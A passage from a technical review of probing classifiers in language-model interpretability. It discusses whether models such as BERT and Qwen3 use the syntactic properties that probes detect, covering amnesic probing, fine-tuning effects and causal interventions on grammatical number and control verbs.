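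Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, scored unseen items separately without rebuilding the training data. With training and test data on the same topics, average F1 across five models was lower on unseen items than overall by 15.8 points for parts of speech, 6.0 for named entities and 1.9 for dependencies. They note that an unseen pair may still contain a frequent word like "of". The small drop for dependencies therefore applies only to the weaker kind of split, in which the pairs are new but their words may not be.

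They also tested larger models on topics missing from the probe's training data. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, F1 fell only from 81.0 to 80.6 on parts of speech and from 44.4 to 41.8 on dependencies. New topics still share most of their ordinary vocabulary with old ones, so this is a milder test than splitting the data by word.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, split the data by difficulty instead of vocabulary. They trained dependency probes on BERT using only pairs of adjacent words and tested them on pairs at least five positions apart. Accuracy did not exceed 46% at any layer. Adding pairs two positions apart to the training data raised it to at most 62%, while a probe trained on pairs at all distances reached up to 85% on the same test items. The probes had evidently learned rules that worked best at the distances they were trained on.

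This doesn't show that BERT lacks a general representation of these relations. Some grammatical relations rarely hold between adjacent words, so the probe may have had few examples of their labels. As Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge, a probe can also learn a cue that works for short links and fail to use a more general one in the same vectors. They suggest applying this kind of split to coreference, where a probe trained on nearby mentions would have to recognise distant ones.

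## Does the model use what the probe finds?

Even on carefully cleaned data, a probe can find a property that the model doesn't use. Researchers have looked for such properties by comparing probe scores with the model's behavior, and by changing the vectors to see whether the output changes.

### Properties that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained encoders on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help to tell the three answers apart. They built similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally large samples of the ordinary data.

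A probe with 200 hidden units then had to identify the tense or number from the vector for a whole sentence. The words that carried the property differed between the probe's training and test data, so memorising them wouldn't help. The table gives accuracies for an encoder that averages the outputs of a recurrent network, where guessing would score 50%.

| Property | GloVe word vectors: ordinary data | GloVe: property constant | Random word vectors: ordinary data | Random: property constant |
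|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Across the four encoders that started from GloVe vectors, holding a property constant in the training data never lowered the probe's score by more than 2.6 points. Scores fell sharply when the word vectors started out random, so most of the information came from GloVe. Even with random vectors, probes scored between 61% and 71%, with little difference between the two kinds of training data. Training may explain little of this remaining accuracy, since probes on untrained networks can also beat chance.

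Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial version of the task from strings of letters, in which one string implied another if both began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Encoders with fewer hidden units retained less information about the "c" but solved the task equally well. A network may therefore keep irrelevant information because it has spare capacity.

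### Probing before and after fine-tuning

Language models learn by predicting words, and almost any property of a sentence can help with that, so it is hard to find an irrelevant one. But researchers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrower task, and then probe it again. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT-base in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, using natural language inference, dependency parsing, and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The table shows how the F1 of edge probes changed, with a random encoder for comparison.

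| Edge probing task | BERT-base | Random encoder | After inference | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Constituents | 84.4 | −12.9 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Dependencies | 95.5 | −18.2 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Named entities | 96.2 | −10.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −15.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −6.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
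| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 84.6 | −12.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Relations | 79.5 | −40.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Scores vary by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs, so many of these changes could be noise. Earlier error analyses found that fine-tuned models often rely on shortcuts, such as words that two sentences share, instead of syntax. Merchant and colleagues conclude that the linguistic information is still available, but the models may not use it in their final predictions.

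Their probes could draw on every layer through scalar mixing, which is one reason for caution. Fine-tuning on inference and SQuAD mainly changed the top layers, so a probe could have kept its score by relying on the lower ones. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, compared the vectors themselves and found that fine-tuning adapts them to the new task while largely preserving their spatial arrangement.

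Ray Choudhury and colleagues, whose probes didn't use the middle layers, also found small changes. They fine-tuned BERT-base on four question-answering datasets. For two of these, they also trained it on copies in which random noun phrases replaced the correct answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Question-answering score | Semantic roles | Coreference | Parts of speech | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
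| None | – | 81.1 | 81.2 | 96.1 | 93.0 |
| SQuAD | 81.9 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 95.3 | 92.4 |
| ReCoRD | 57.0 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 95.8 | 93.4 |
| MultiRC | 63.7 | 80.7 | 82.3 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 94.3 | 90.9 |
| SQuAD, random answers | 7.4 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 91.7 | 86.8 |
| HotpotQA, random answers | 12.5 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 92.0 | 86.2 |

Training BERT on random answers reduced its F1 on SQuAD questions to 7.4, but the probe's coreference score only fell from 81.2 to 78.9. Always answering "no" scores 78.3, so the probe on the original BERT was less than 3 points above this baseline, and the training removed about four fifths of that lead. Linear probes like this one are poorly suited to coreference, so the score had little room to fall. For named entities, the probe's error rate nearly doubled.

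A model trained to give random noun phrases as answers will answer badly however well its encoder represents the text, so the low question-answering scores don't show that the encoder lost grammatical information.

### A dataset that requires coreference

Ray Choudhury and colleagues wanted a task that needs a particular skill, so they used Quoref, a dataset of questions written to require coreference. One passage introduces a hitman called Frankie Bono and later mentions that "he" goes to buy a revolver. The question asks for the first name of the person who buys it.

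Researchers compared a model trained in full on Quoref with one whose encoder stayed frozen while only the small question-answering layers learned. The fully trained model reached an F1 of 69.5 and the frozen one 10.2. To exclude questions with shortcuts, the researchers removed those that a simple rule could answer by picking a name of the right type from the sentence most like the question. They also removed those that either model could still answer after random strings replaced the pronouns. On the remaining questions, the fully trained model scored 38.4 and the frozen one 6.8.

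Yet the coreference edge probe scored 83.1 on the fully trained encoder and 81.7 on the frozen one, a gap within the variation between runs. Ray Choudhury and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe missed a real difference in what the encoders had learned. Alternatively, the original BERT may represent coreference about as well as the fully trained encoder, and full training may have mostly taught the model to use that information. The frozen model did badly on every question-answering dataset they tried, so its failure on Quoref isn't specific to coreference.

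When coreferent and non-coreferent pairs were scored separately, the encoder trained on Quoref gained 13.3 points on the coreferent pairs and lost 1.2 on the others. Non-coreferent pairs are much more common, so the overall score rose by only 1.9 points. The probe gained about three correct answers for every one it lost, which suggests that the encoder had improved. The gain and loss alone would not show this, because a probe that simply labeled more pairs coreferent would also produce them.

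For the other tasks, the researchers separated items that a lookup table built from the training data could answer (easy) from those it couldn't (hard). The encoder with the lowest scores lost 4.8 points on the easy named entities and 12.5 on the hard ones. For parts of speech, it lost 4.0 and 12.3. Edge probe scores therefore look stable under fine-tuning partly because of the easy items in the test data. This weakens the case that models keep linguistic information they don't use, because the information may have changed more than the overall scores suggest.

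### Removing a property from the vectors

A more direct test is to remove a property and see what the model gets wrong. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT-base with the following procedure:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as the part of speech, from the model's vectors.
2. Project each vector so that it no longer varies in the direction the probe relied on.
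3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors, and repeat until the probe does no better than always giving the most common label, to within one point.
4. Pass the final vectors to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

If the probe's weights for a label form the vector $\theta$, the projection is

$$h' = h - \frac{\theta^{T} h}{\lVert \theta \rVert^2}\, \theta$$

If $\theta = (3, 4)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, then $\theta^T h = 10$ and $\lVert \theta \rVert^2 = 25$, so $h' = (2, 1) - 0.4 \times (3, 4) = (0.8, -0.6)$. The probe's score for the new vector is $3 \times 0.8 - 4 \times 0.6 = 0$, and it would be zero for any other word after the same projection. This probe can no longer predict the property, but another probe may predict it from a different direction, so the procedure repeats.

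Deleting directions can harm a model's performance whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. If that did as much damage, they would conclude that there was no evidence the model used the property. In another control, they gave the model the correct labels for the property, retrained its final step, and checked whether its performance recovered.

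The next table shows results for BERT's last layer, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. The words were visible in the input, so BERT identified 94% of them correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
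| Parts of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe finds but the model doesn't seem to need. The probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information slightly improved word prediction. The model may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. By contrast, removing part-of-speech information hurt word prediction far more than removing an equal number of random directions.

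Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels are important for predicting words, but their evidence for this is weak. To remove the labels, they removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions lowered accuracy nearly as much. When they hid each word from BERT, as in its original training, both kinds of removal left an accuracy of 4.7%, which by their own criterion is no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels.

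They report that a property's probe accuracy didn't correlate with its importance to the model. The rank correlation was close to zero (absolute value 0.085, p = 0.87), but it counts all of the damage, including what removing random directions would have caused. Counting only the damage beyond that random control gives a correlation of about 0.58. Both figures cover only six properties, which is too few to mean much, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence than either correlation.

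BERT's mistakes are also good evidence that it uses parts of speech. With the words hidden, removing information about the 12 parts of speech from its vectors lowered accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT began to predict content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number it replaced with a noun or verb rose from 200 to 3,982. General damage to the vectors would be unlikely to produce such a specific pattern.

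The layers where a property matters can differ from those where a probe finds it. When the words were visible, probes could identify the 12 parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. Removing part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11, where it lowered the model's accuracy by 41 points, although the pipeline view places parts of speech in the early layers. When the words were hidden, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could extract the tags accurately only in layers near the end.

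### Incomplete removal and collateral damage

If an intervention has no effect, the model may not use the property, or the procedure may have left some of it behind. Amnesic probing removes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers recovered most of their accuracy, ending 6 to 13 points below normal. Incomplete removal is less of a concern for their result on phrase boundaries, because the only step after that removal was the scoring of candidate words, which is linear and couldn't use information in a non-linear form.

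A large effect can also mislead, because removing one property may damage others that correlate with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) raised this objection to removal with linear probes. More powerful methods don't necessarily help, because removing a property more completely may also do more harm to the rest of the representation, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out.

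Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems. They trained separate probes, on separate data, to check the vectors after an intervention. Completeness, $c$, is how close the checking probe's probabilities for the target property come to the intended ones. Selectivity, $s$, is how little the probabilities for another property change, which is a different measure from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. When the aim is to switch a property to another value, the formulas are

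$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*), \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{P}_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}})}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{2cs}{c + s}$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance, from 0 to 1, between two sets of probabilities, and $m$ is the largest possible distance from the starting point. A hat marks probabilities after the intervention, and $P^*$ is the intended result. The reliability $R$ combines the two scores in the same way that F1 combines precision and recall.

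For example, suppose an intervention is meant to change the subject of "the boy with the keys" from singular to plural. Afterwards, the checking probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so $c$ is 0.9. But the probability that the noun "keys" is plural has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4. The distance is 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, so $s$ is 0.5 and the reliability is 0.64.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences like this one. No method was reliable at every layer. Non-linear methods were more reliable in the early and middle layers, and linear ones in the later layers. Methods that switched a property to another value were far more reliable than those meant to erase it, including the procedure behind amnesic probing. One possible reason is that erasing grammatical number produces a vector unlike any the model normally processes, while switching it to plural produces an ordinary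 one.

The more reliable interventions also changed the model's behaviour more, which makes it less likely that large effects come mostly from unintended damage to other information. But the study covers one old model and two properties with two values each, and it uses probes to judge whether probe-based interventions worked. If the checking probes miss some form of the target property, the completeness scores will be too high.

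### Grammatical number

Probe results best match what a model uses when the property is simple and a task clearly requires it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) studied how BERT chooses between "goes" and "go" in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys ... to the movies". BERT can't choose reliably without the information that "boy" is singular.

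Lasri and colleagues found that linear probes could recover nearly all the information about a noun's grammatical number at every layer of BERT. The masked verb's position held no information about number at first, but gained it up to the middle layers. They then removed number using the same procedure as amnesic probing. Removing it from the noun harmed the choice of verb only up to layer 8, and removing it from the verb's position did so only after layer 9. The harm closely tracked the amount of information destroyed, as one would expect if BERT copies number from the noun to the verb and then uses it there.

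The researchers also took the directions that probes had learned on verbs and removed them from nouns, and did the same in reverse. Neither removal harmed the model. This is a useful check on whether removing directions does damage regardless of which ones are removed. It also indicates that BERT encodes grammatical number separately for nouns and verbs.

A probe trained on nouns and verbs together was also nearly perfect, but removing its directions had little effect at the verb's position. So even for this property, a probe can score very well using directions the model doesn't depend on.

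Lasri and colleagues blocked attention between tokens to see how the noun's grammatical number reaches the verb. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when the verb's position couldn't attend to the noun, and by up to 40 when no token could. Much of the information must therefore pass through other words in the sentence. An edge probe that succeeds on a verb and its subject wouldn't reveal this route.

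*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) extended this kind of test to newer models. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a few active features out of many possible ones. Removing the plural features from "men" in a prompt such as "the men in the park" made the 70-million-parameter Pythia produce singular verbs instead of plural ones. Singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and defaults to singular. Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) gave similar results.

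Pythia also had features on plural nouns that didn't affect the verb. A probe for number could rely on either kind of feature, so its accuracy wouldn't show which ones Pythia uses.

### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether models with higher syntactic probe scores also handle grammar better. They tested 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Three kinds of linear probe recovered dependency trees from the models' vectors. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence than to a minimally different ungrammatical one.

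Models that scored 10 points higher on the structural probe scored only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average, and the relationship wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12). The probe scores explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores. A second probe gave almost the same result, and a third, which also predicted the direction of each link, had no relationship with BLiMP.

Only one of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena showed a significant relationship: anaphor agreement, such as the choice between "himself" and "herself", where two of the probes explained 27% and 36% of the variation. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that syntax is the reason, because a control probe unrelated to sentence structure also produced a significant result. That probe, trained to predict how similar two words' GloVe vectors are, predicted how well models handled irregular word forms.

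A whole tree contains many links that don't matter for a given pair of sentences, so the researchers also checked the critical link alone, such as the one between a verb and its subject, in four difficult sets. In three of them, the probe's success on that link matched the model's success on the pair only 40–60% of the time for most models. If the probe and the model were each right on half of the items and their successes were unrelated, they would match 50% of the time.

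These results are strong evidence against using a probe's score to predict how well a model will do on grammar. They are weaker evidence that the models don't use the structure that the probes find, because Agarwal and colleagues didn't intervene on the vectors. All 32 models could depend on syntactic information and still differ in accuracy for other reasons. The probes also make mistakes, especially on distant links, that don't affect the model's accuracy.

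### From single words to relations

Removing a relation is harder than removing a property of a word. If coreference depends on whether an entry in one mention's vector matches an entry in the other's, a linear probe can't detect it, as in the XOR example. Amnesic probing would then remove nothing, even though a model could easily compare the two entries. An intervention on coreference has to change one mention's vector to match or differ from the other's, or use a probe that can combine the two vectors.

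*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) studied a relation that is close to a semantic role. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John should. Linguists call these object control and subject control. A model that always picked the nearest name would get the first sentence right and the second wrong. The test has 48 such sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German.

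The researchers measured how often each model chose the right person in two question formats. They also applied each model's own output step to the vectors at each layer to see which name it favoured, and trained linear probes on the vectors of the names and the verb. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Model's answers | Output step, best layer | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
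| Qwen3 0.6B, base | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, instruction-tuned | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's was largest for subject control in the small instruction-tuned Qwen3. The probe identified the right person 90% of the time, but the model answered only 25% of the direct questions correctly. Lu and colleagues conclude that models encode who controls the action but often answer with the nearest name instead.

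Their own checks make this conclusion doubtful. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, because the probe's score is its best across all layers and five token combinations, while the model's is an average. More seriously, the main verb determines the answer, so a probe can learn that "promised" goes with the first name. All eight German subject-control sentences use the same verb. When the researchers tested probes on verbs missing from the training data, accuracy on subject control fell by at least 30 points in the six smaller models. The probes had apparently learned about particular verbs rather than the relation.

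Only the 14-billion-parameter model passed this test, with a probe accuracy of 94% on new verbs. In one of the main question formats, the model got 58% of the subject-control items right. But when Lu and colleagues averaged over both orders of the answer options, it got 94% or 96%, depending on the format. So the one model with a trustworthy probe result seems to use nearly all of what the probe finds. The large gaps in the smaller models depend on probes that failed the test.

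Lu and colleagues also intervened on the small instruction-tuned Qwen3, pushing its vectors along the direction that the probe had learned. This didn't correct any of the model's 18 wrong answers to subject-control questions, at any strength. The model evidently didn't rely on that direction, which fits the probe's failure on new verbs.

Replacing the vectors did have an effect. The researchers took the vectors for the two names and the verb from a different sentence of the same type, inserted them at one layer, and counted how many wrong answers this corrected. They then compared sentences that the model had answered correctly with sentences that it hadn't. For subject-control questions, vectors from the correctly answered sentences corrected more answers, by the following margins:

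| Model | Layer of best probe | Layer of largest effect | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 7 | 9 | 24 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, base | 18 | 18–20 | 21 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 26 | 37 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 27 | 19 |

In the base models, the vectors mattered most at about the layer where the probe did best, but in the instruction-tuned models they mattered most ten layers later. The exact layers are uncertain because there were so few sentences, and the effect was sometimes negative for object control. Because the replacement swaps everything in the three vectors at once, it can show which layers affect the answer, but not that the model is using the same information there as the probe.
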